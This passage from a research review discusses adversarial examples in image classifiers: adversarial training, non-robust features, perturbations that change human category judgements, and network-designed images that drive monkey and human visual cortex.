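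Kriegeskorte's main reason is that any learning system sees a limited number of examples and must generalise from them to an enormous space of possible images. Its assumptions about how to do so are never perfect, so he thinks some images will inevitably exploit the errors. But he adds that an attacker might also need to hold the image precisely still on the retina. A perturbation that works at only one position would lose its effect whenever the eyes moved.

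Fort, whose multi-resolution classifier appeared earlier, takes the opposite view. He thinks no small change could generally make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker could calculate how every pixel affects the brain's answer. He believes human vision works in a fundamentally different way from current networks. This is a judgement, since nobody has enough access to the brain's connections to test it. His claim allows for exceptions with ambiguous pictures, such as the tiny perturbed images that he found could also change what people saw.

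The weak effects in the paired experiments are compatible with both positions. Perturbations from networks should have little effect on people if people have no strong adversarial images, or if each person has different ones, which these perturbations will almost always miss.

Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on images designed to make two networks disagree. Each network agreed with people's two-way choices 65% to 72% of the time when the images targeted other networks, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, when the images targeted the network itself. The images in such experiments never target people directly, so people may look less vulnerable than they are.

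Reznik and colleagues say they cannot tell whether individual people have similar weaknesses, but their results limit how much of the difference between people and networks such weaknesses could explain. On the same images, two participants agreed 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other robust networks agreed with a participant only 67.3% of the time. The images targeted neither the participants nor these networks, so the remaining 14-point gap does not come from targeting only one side.

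Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closer to targeting individuals by training networks to imitate them. They first collected 246 people's answers to about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person about 5% better than a network adjusted to the whole group, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people.

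They then recruited 18 people for a laboratory experiment:

1. Each person labelled about 500 ambiguous digits.
2. The researchers adjusted a separate network to each person's answers.
3. For each of 18 pairs of people, they generated about 180 new digits. One person's network had to see, for example, a 3, and the other person's a 7. A diffusion model kept the images looking like handwriting.
4. Both people labelled the new digits.

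The two people split between the intended digits about 3% more often than on the first set of images. When they split, the share of cases in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. Some differences between people are therefore stable enough for a network to learn from a few hundred answers and use in new images.

However, these images were ambiguous from the start, and the method did not limit how far they could differ from a clear original. Kriegeskorte's suggestion concerns images that everyone else would still read correctly. A closer test would start from a clear 3, allow only a small perturbation, and check whether the person whose network was targeted misread it more often than other people.

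## Why do networks trained to resist attack produce changes people can see?

Perturbations made on robust networks can change people's answers far more than those made on ordinary networks, which mostly change them by a few percentage points. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a single robust network to alter photographs so that about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Robust networks learn from the same photographs and labels as ordinary ones, so the difference must come from how they learn. The leading explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns that predict labels well but mean nothing to people.

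### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers a network's average error on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average error on the worst version of each image within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

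Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for its error, x for an image, y for the right label and δ for the perturbation. E is the average over all images. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand the attack.

The inner search uses projected gradient descent. Like Elsayed and colleagues' algorithm, it repeatedly takes a small step based on the sign of the gradient, then brings the image back within the budget. The full training procedure is as follows.

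1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Take several steps that raise the error, returning to the budget each time.
3. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to the next batch.

The network changes with every batch, so each batch needs a new attack. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

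The method would fail if the inner search often missed the worst perturbation, because the network would then learn to resist only weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in many different places, but the error was nearly the same at each. The researchers conjecture that no method based on gradients alone will find much worse perturbations. Their best networks still labelled 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

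### Why faint patterns become a liability

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show what adversarial training does to a classifier. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many faint features each equal the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

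Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and η is 0.03. A single faint feature gives the right class only 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the faint features over the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the faint features from 0.03 to −0.03 for class +1, so predictions based on that average are almost always wrong. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and is still right 95% of the time.

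The same comparison shows what adversarial training penalises. For a linear score with weights wᵢ, the worst change within the budget lowers the evidence for the right class by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. If each classifier has a total weight of 1, the average evidence left after the attack is:

- Faint features only: 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03
- Strong feature only: 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84

Adversarial training minimises the error that remains after this subtraction, so it shifts the weight to the strong feature. Accuracy on unaltered examples then drops from 99.9% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in their task, because a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered examples can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

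### Useful patterns that people can't see

The argument applies to real images only if photographs contain such faint, useful patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they contain many. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

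E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min_{‖δ‖≤ε} y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it unreliable. Training a classifier only to predict labels does not favour ears or a tail over a pattern people can't see that predicts the label equally well. On this view, an adversarial perturbation works by changing patterns that the network learned because they help it classify images correctly.

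Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network only on images with labels that look wrong to people.

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Store the result with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

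The researchers picked the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other (every dog became a "cat", for example). Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. The last column is for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine animal groups.

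| Training images | CIFAR-10, original study | CIFAR-10, repeat | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The fixed rule gives the clearer evidence, although its accuracies are lower. A network that had learned from the visible animals would call an unaltered dog a "cat" and score below chance. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target class. In the random version, the perturbations may also contain weak traces of visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces can account for a little of the accuracy.

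Non-robust features could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint pattern, a perturbation that changes it will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Perturbations made with the ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

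In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the faint patterns from the training set. They synthesised images that kept mainly the features a robust network used, and an ordinary network trained on these images became partly robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network labelled 42.2% of test images correctly under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. Under attacks of 8/255, however, it labelled only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had returned, because a network can build much the same robust feature out of fragile parts. Filtering the images once is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, which discourages fragile features throughout learning.

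### A competing account from geometry

Adversarial examples can also arise without any faint, useful patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Only distance from the centre separates the classes. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so some points on each sphere would get the wrong label.

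Such rare errors can still be close to almost every input. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. If a classifier is wrong only where the first coordinate exceeds 5.2/√n, it is wrong on about one point in 10 million. But a typical point's first coordinate is close to zero, so the point has to move only about 5.2/√n to reach the errors. For a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528 and that distance is 0.013. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, roughly 100 times as far.

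Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so this calculation shows only that a highly accurate network can still make errors very close to inputs it classifies correctly. It also can't explain the experiment with mislabelled images. If perturbations led only to stray errors in one network, another network couldn't use them to learn to recognise real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues found evidence for both kinds. For each network they attacked, Crawford's team trained four copies from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' answers, it has probably altered a pattern in the data. If it changes only the attacked network's answer, the team calls it an adversarial bug.

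Crawford and colleagues made bugs, perturbations that fooled one network but not its copies, and used them to repeat the experiment with mislabelled images. The new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the right label for 86% of bugs, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary perturbations. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected the copies. At 8/255, almost all successful attacks noticeably affected the copies, so the larger attacks mostly changed patterns that several networks had learned.

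Adversarial training protects against both kinds. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average smallest change needed to alter these common patterns from an ℓ2 distance of 0.38 to 1.61. Attacks on a robust network therefore have to alter something larger, though people may not recognise it.

### Pictures from one robust network

To see what these larger changes contained, Tsipras and colleagues trained robust networks on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 1, then let an attack change test images by up to 40. With an ordinary network, the attacked images looked like noisy copies of the originals. With robust networks, they often looked like animals of another class. Even before any optimisation, the gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

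The researchers attribute this to the choice of budget, which defines a set of changes that people are expected to ignore. Training makes the network ignore them too. By this reasoning, training removes only some of the features that people don't use, so people may not use all the features that remain.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate pictures. For each class, they computed the average training photograph and how the pixel values vary together. They drew a random starting image with these statistics, then used the gradient to change it so that the classifier's error for that class fell, staying within a fixed distance of the start. They used no smoothness penalty and no pretrained generator. They describe the results as diverse and realistic, and they showed random samples rather than selected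 ones. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so high accuracy can't explain its success at synthesis.

Two automatic measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when images are varied and a standard classifier labels them confidently. The robust network's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure, the robust network's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to make other networks confident too. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look real to people. The starting images also act as a mild image prior, because they contain the typical colours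 of the class.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the representations in a robust network's inner layers are approximately invertible, which means that one can recover roughly what an image looked like from the network's activity. Changing an image to raise the activity of a single unit can add a visible property such as stripes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), discussed in a later section, reports that people find it easier to classify images that leave a robust network's response unchanged than images that do the same for an ordinary network. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better pictures when it is steered by the gradients of a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one.

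An ensemble of ordinary networks achieves less than an adversarially trained network while using more computation, and non-robust features may explain why. These features come from the training data, so many networks learn the same ones and averaging does not remove them. Adversarial training penalises reliance on a faint feature whether or not other networks share it. This fits the earlier results, where ensembles of ordinary networks relied heavily on a starting photograph or an image prior. The comparison is indirect because the starting images and priors differed from those used by Santurkar and colleagues.

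Adversarial training doesn't always remove strong features that people would ignore. Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn images of horses into zebras using one robust classifier, but found that the animal didn't change meaningfully because the classifier relied on the background.

### Changing what people report

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet50 to alter photographs from Restricted ImageNet, then tested people on the images. One version was an ordinary network, and the others were robust networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to make two kinds of change. Disruption pushed an image away from its own category without specifying a new one, and targeted modulation pushed it towards one of the other eight categories.

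The researchers concentrated on changes of up to 30. Studies of adversarial attacks typically allow changes of 3 or less, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 30 would shift every pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. People can see a change of this size, but a random one has little effect on how they label the image. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, a version of the same study with a different title, reports that people mislabelled 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random changes.

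The 119 participants worked online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200. Participants then chose one of nine categories, with no time limit. The researchers used simple trials with a circle or a triangle to estimate how often each person answered at random. The average was 4.9%, so correcting for it made little difference.

Disruptions of size 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed the category in about 90% of people's answers. Disruptions of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. This is the most informative control, because the architecture and photographs were also the same and only the training differed. The network trained at a budget of 1 had less influence on people, and the one trained at 10 needed larger changes than the one trained at 3 to produce the same effect.

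The researchers repeated the disruption test with changes of size 20 and display times from 17 to 800 milliseconds. The effect was largely stable between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so a short display doesn't explain the result. The changes also swayed people much more than those in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment did. Size can't explain that difference, because the changes in that experiment could reach an ℓ2 distance of nearly 49, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

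Targeted modulation is a stricter test because spoiling the picture would not lead people to one particular category. With the robust network's changes at a budget of 30, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The ordinary network's changes again had no effect. The researchers also blended each photograph with a random one from the target category, within the same budget, and people chose the target no more often than they did for unaltered images. A budget of 30 is therefore too small for blending to work, so the robust network's changes must suggest the target more efficiently.

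The method also worked from other starting images.

| Starting image | Answers that matched the target |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from another source | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure is highest for noise, perhaps because noise contains no object to compete with the target. But some targets made from noise looked unconvincing, and participants had to choose one of the nine categories whatever they saw. The results for photographs are stronger evidence, since choosing the target meant rejecting the animal or object that the original photograph plainly showed.

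The researchers also tried targets outside the network's nine categories, such as koalas and lobsters. They moved the image's representation towards the average for 60 example photographs. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often. The changes therefore depend on more than the network's nine output scores.

Gaziv and colleagues call the changes "wormholes", short routes through the space of images between very different perceptions. Whether they reveal a weakness in human vision depends on what counts as a mistake. The 90% figure counts any answer other than the original category as an error, but if an altered dog now has a crab's claws, "crab" may be a fair description of the picture. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this view, arguing that to attack a truly robust classifier is to look for the smallest change that alters what an image looks like to people. On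 this view, the experiment shows that surprisingly few changes can redraw a picture, not that people are seeing an illusion.

On either reading, the network and people are both strongly sensitive to the same changes. But people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did to be equally disrupted. The result also doesn't show that networks and people share category boundaries. People missed the target category in about 40% of cases, and Reznik and colleagues found clear differences between robust networks' categories and people's, which a later section examines. Gaziv and colleagues also tested mainly one architecture, and they don't know which changes work on everyone and which work only on some people.

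The same technique can make an image easier to recognise by moving it towards its own category. In a follow-up published in 2025, Gaziv and other researchers used robust networks to select and enhance images for people learning new visual categories, and reported that this improved their learning. Learning is a more demanding measure than recognition. Doing better with enhanced images shows only that people can see the enhancement, but if they later do better with ordinary images too, the enhancement must have drawn their attention to features that distinguish the categories.

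### Other routes to robustness

Children don't learn to see by resisting millions of computed attacks, and Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that human vision becomes robust this way. Other training methods can help show whether the attacks themselves matter or only the features a network ends up using.

One training method uses recordings from the human brain instead of attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied seven networks that had learned to label images while also matching one of their last layers to activity in a region of the visual cortex, with a different region for each network. Robustness increased from networks guided by early regions, which respond to simple features, to those guided by later regions, which are more involved in recognising objects. Networks guided by random signals, or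 by brain responses to the wrong images, were less robust, so the benefit must come from the relation between each image and the brain's response to it, not simply from having a second training goal.

Brain guidance might work by making networks rely less on fine detail. Shao and colleagues analysed the perturbations that fooled each network to measure how much it relied on different levels of detail. More robust networks relied less on the finest detail and more on a middle band of detail that people depend on to recognise objects. Across the guided and control networks, the rank correlation between robustness and reliance on this middle band was 0.98.

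Shao and colleagues tested whether this strong correlation was causal by training new networks on sets in which 30% or 50% of the images kept their structure only at chosen levels of detail. Shifting the networks' reliance towards the middle band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Shifting it towards coarse detail made them only modestly more robust, even though it changed their reliance on detail much more than brain guidance had. The researchers conclude that the shift away from fine detail is probably a by-product of more human-like representations and not the main source of robustness.

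This result helps in interpreting two related papers. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail makes networks behave more like people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how human vision develops. These networks recognised blurred images almost as well as people do and resisted adversarial attacks better than the baseline. Both approaches may help, but a preference for coarse detail can explain only part of what adversarial training or brain guidance achieves.

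Some kinds of robustness leave a network's features largely unchanged. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. It removed many adversarial bugs and improved resistance to very small attacks, but the smallest change that altered the common patterns stayed at 0.38, as in an ordinary network. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of robustness using videos. Human vision represents the successive frames of a natural video along a straighter path than the raw pixels follow. Adversarial training made image classifiers' representations straighter, but training them to resist other kinds of image damage did not.

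More robustness isn't always better, either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that a network's gradients look meaningful when it resists changes that make an image unnatural but still responds to changes that turn one natural image into another. A network with too little robustness responds to noise, but too much makes it ignore useful differences as well. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with intermediate robustness had the gradients most like those of a separate model of natural images. In the experiments with people, too, the network trained at a budget of 3 had more effect than those trained at 1 or 10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier had recognisable gradients even though it resisted few attacks, so high robustness isn't strictly necessary.

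These comparisons suggest that the features a network learns matter more than the attacks used to train it. Brain-guided networks would test this directly. If people saw the intended animal in these networks' perturbations, as they did with Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks, adversarial training would be only one of several ways to learn features that people can see.

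## Do images designed on a network drive the brain as predicted?

The experiments described so far recorded people's answers, from which we can infer little about the brain activity behind them. Several laboratories have used networks to design images for particular neurons in monkeys, then recorded how those neurons responded. The images usually change the neurons' activity in the predicted direction, though less than predicted, and images designed on robust networks work best. By other measures, however, robust networks and monkey cortex encode ordinary pictures quite differently.

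### From recordings to a designed image

Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Each electrode usually picks up signals from several neighbouring neurons, which together count as one site. A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Show a monkey many photographs and record how fast each site fires.
2. Fit a brain-predicting model, which converts a network's activity into a predicted firing rate for each site.
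3. Optimise an image to raise the predicted rate of a chosen site.
4. Show the monkey the image, record the site and compare the result with the prediction.

The conversion in the second step is usually a weighted sum:

r̂(x) = w · f(x) + b

Here f(x) is the activity of one network layer for image x, w is the list of fitted weights, b is a constant and r̂ is the predicted firing rate. The third step uses the gradient of r̂ with respect to the pixels.

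Recording from neurons tests internal representations more directly than asking people to choose a label. A firing rate can change even when a person would choose the same label, and it doesn't depend on which labels the experimenter offers. The model also predicts how large the change should be. But fitting the model to a neuron helps the network, because the fit can use the features that suit that neuron and ignore the rest. If the images then drive the neuron as predicted, the network contains suitable features, but its own labels may depend on different ones.

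### Stronger responses and deceptive faces

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used this approach in 2019 with a model based on AlexNet. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes their two tests. In one, synthesised images activated chosen neurons more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did. In the other, the goal was to activate one neuron strongly while leaving other recorded neurons quiet, and the synthesised images came closer to it than any of the naturalistic images did.

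Yuan and colleagues tried to change the category that neurons signalled. They altered photographs of human faces to resemble monkey faces, and recorded face-selective neurons in two monkeys. A classifier trained on this activity could tell unaltered human faces from monkey faces about 98% of the time. An alteration succeeded if the classifier labelled the neurons' response to the altered face "monkey". The largest alterations had a mean squared error of 800, or a typical change of about 28 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Replacing a human face with the closest of 250 monkey faces would have given an error of about 2,800.

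A brain-predicting model fitted to 22 neurons produced alterations that succeeded 19% of the time at this size. Blending each face with a version that another network had translated into a monkey face succeeded 21% of the time. Turning those changes upside down still gave 16%, which suggests that much of the effect did not depend on where the changes fell. No other control exceeded 4%. Perturbations optimised on an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on the neurons, or on people who saw each image for 1.5 seconds. When the task was to make monkey faces look human, blending in an aligned human face succeeded 69% of the time, and the brain-predicting model had no advantage.

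The model used to design the altered faces explained about 40% of the variation in neurons' responses to new photographs, but models fitted to unaltered images failed to predict responses to the altered faces. People's answers matched the monkey neurons' responses about as closely as differences between individuals allowed. The networks' labels matched both the people's answers and the neurons' responses only weakly.

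### How far can a small change push a neuron?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested much smaller image changes than the easily visible ones Yuan and colleagues used. For each site, they measured the largest change in firing rate they could produce within a limit on how much the image could change, then divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. This puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

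The researchers recorded 21 IT sites over six days. Each day they optimised perturbations on their current model, showed the perturbed images to a monkey and retrained the model on the responses. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, which is a smaller change than turning a single black pixel white, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, but not lower, because the researchers had to attack the neurons through an imperfect model, whereas they could compute exact gradients for the networks. On this measure, individual IT sites are therefore no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network.

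Small perturbations could even make a site respond more to its least favourite category than to its favourite. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that a site responded to least, such as dogs, and optimised them to raise its firing rate. Across 17 sites, a budget of about 4 was enough on average to match the response to the site's favourite category. At a budget of 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. Most of these images still didn't look like the favourite category.

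Monkeys may still perceive such images correctly. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Herzog, 2022) argues that the robustness of single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for the robustness of the whole system. Suppose the brain decides by averaging the responses of 1,000 neurons. A perturbation that moves one neuron's response by three standard deviations moves the average by only 0.003 of a standard deviation. Conversely, 1,000 tiny shifts in the same direction could change the decision even though no single neuron appears sensitive. Herzog assumes that the monkey still saw the original object. The experiment could not test this, because the monkey only had to keep its gaze steady.

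### Steering several neurons at once

If the brain uses patterns across many neurons, a better test is to change a whole pattern. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) did this with about ten IT sites at a time, in six experiments on three monkeys. On the first day they recorded the sites' responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the monkeys the next day.

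They treated the sites' activity as a point in a space with one dimension per site. A perturbation δ moves that point by

Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

where f is now the predicted activity of all the sites. The experimenters choose a direction û, such as "raise site 3 and leave the others alone". The intended effect is the part of Δ that lies along û, and everything else is a side effect. The optimisation rewards the intended effect and heavily penalises side effects beyond a small allowance. All the quantities are in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, and 4σ covers roughly the distance from its weakest response to its strongest.

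In one experiment, a site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to unaltered photographs, and averaged 514 for the altered versions. Another site had a natural range of 27 to 164 and averaged 152 for the altered versions, so the method sometimes only brought the response to every picture close to the top of the natural range. The other sites' responses mostly changed little. For more complicated target patterns, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ, about two and a half times the typical side effect. The changes to the photographs were nearly invisible.

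The model was better at predicting which patterns would be easy to produce than how large the effects would be. Depending on the pattern, it predicted average effects of roughly 4σ to 10σ, well above those measured. Differences between monkey vision and the network could explain this gap, but so could errors in the fit. To check this, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from the network itself and repeated the fitting. Even with far more training images, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was only a fifth of what was predicted. A shortfall in real neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network and the brain use different features.

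### Equal predictions, unequal control

Many networks predict neurons' responses to photographs about equally well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well two such networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, could control neurons. The researchers fitted both models to face-selective sites in two macaques, using 800 photographs, and both predicted responses to new photographs with similar accuracy. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from images that should suppress a site to images that should excite it.

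| Correlation between predicted and measured responses | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the robust network | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Images from the ordinary network | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The researchers also synthesised images that would excite a site according to one model and suppress it according to the other. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Its images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. These results come from only five sites per monkey, but the synthesised images distinguished two models that ordinary photographs could not.

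Wang (2025), in the conference abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the same group's extension of the comparison to ten networks and five macaques. The recordings covered earlier visual areas as well as IT. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons most reliably. Reznik and colleagues cite the resulting 2026 study by Prince and colleagues for the same conclusion.

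*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model that predicts brain responses well can still fail to control them. Fine detail varies little across natural photographs, so a wrong weight on a fine feature hardly affects predictions. But an optimiser moves the image in the direction of the weights, and a large wrong weight dominates that direction.

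This can be severe. Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a true weight of 1. Across photographs, this feature has a standard deviation of 10, while a fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted model correctly gives the coarse feature a weight of 1 but gives the fine feature a weight of 5 instead of 0.

- **Prediction:** the wrong weight adds an error of about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to a signal of about 10. If the features are independent, predictions and responses still correlate at 0.999.
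- **Control:** the model's steepest direction is (1, 5). A step of length 1 in this direction should raise the response by √26 ≈ 5.1, but it raises the real response by only 1/√26 ≈ 0.2.

The model overestimates the effect of its own image 26-fold, but it correctly predicts the response to another model's image in which only the coarse feature is increased. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in the real comparison, where some networks whose own images could not drive neurons still predicted which images from other networks would. The unsuccessful networks also tended to add fine detail. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns, so a robust network should be less prone to this kind of error.

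### Predictions without recordings

Some studies optimise images on brain-predicting models without testing the images on a brain. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted 14 networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to existing functional MRI scans of four people, in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. Functional MRI measures blood-oxygen changes in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

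The models predicted the brain scans about equally well, but perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 5 drastically changed the predictions of ordinary networks and changed those of robust networks much less. Perturbations made on one ordinary model often had little effect on another. Those made on robust models transferred better and produced more meaningful changes.

McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a change people can't see should not greatly alter a good model's prediction. Guo and colleagues' recordings make this less certain, because barely noticeable image changes altered the responses of single sites in monkeys. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so its response may be steadier, but only new scans can show whether the stable models are right.

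The same limitation applies to *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). TRIBE v2 predicts human brain scans from the activity of networks, including one trained on video. Bladon and Bent optimised still images for seven brain regions without a pretrained generator. Images for a face region contained eyes, noses and mouths in all five runs, although the researchers replaced one of the five displayed images with the clearest face they had produced. Images for a place region contained parallel lines but no recognisable places.

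TRIBE v2 predicted a response of 0.34 to the best face image, about four times the 0.08 it predicted for a photograph of a face. The real face region might respond far less than predicted, as monkey neurons did in the control experiments.

Researchers have used human brain scans to test a related method, BrainDiVE, which steers a diffusion model with a model that predicts brain activity. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* reports that BrainDiVE's images strongly activated the intended regions in 12 new participants and gave higher measures of category selectivity than natural images. Diffusion models produce realistic pictures even without this steering, so the comparison with natural images is more informative than the strong activation alone.

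### Robust networks resemble one another more than a monkey

To control a neuron, a network must correctly predict how the neuron responds to certain changes in an image. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* instead compares how networks and brains sort ordinary images. It uses recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The recordings cover 100 neurons per monkey from IT and V4, an earlier visual area.

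The monkeys made no decisions, so the researchers computed decision variables from the recordings. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the axis through the neurons' activity that best separated the two. An image's decision variable is its position on this axis, which shows how carlike or planelike the activity is. They did the same for each network and correlated the positions image by image. Because they calculated the correlations within each category, two systems could not score highly just by telling cars from planes. They corrected for noise with a method that splits the neurons or units into halves.

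| Systems compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Two robust networks | 0.69 |
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| An ordinary network and a monkey | 0.29 |
| A robust network and a monkey | 0.27 |
| A network trained on larger datasets and a monkey | 0.24 |

Adversarial training therefore made networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The nine robust networks may agree because they learned from the same photographs through similar kinds of training. The figure for agreement between monkeys is less certain because it comes from a single pair, and it fell to 0.41 for IT neurons alone. When the researchers used both areas, it was still well above the agreement between networks and monkeys.

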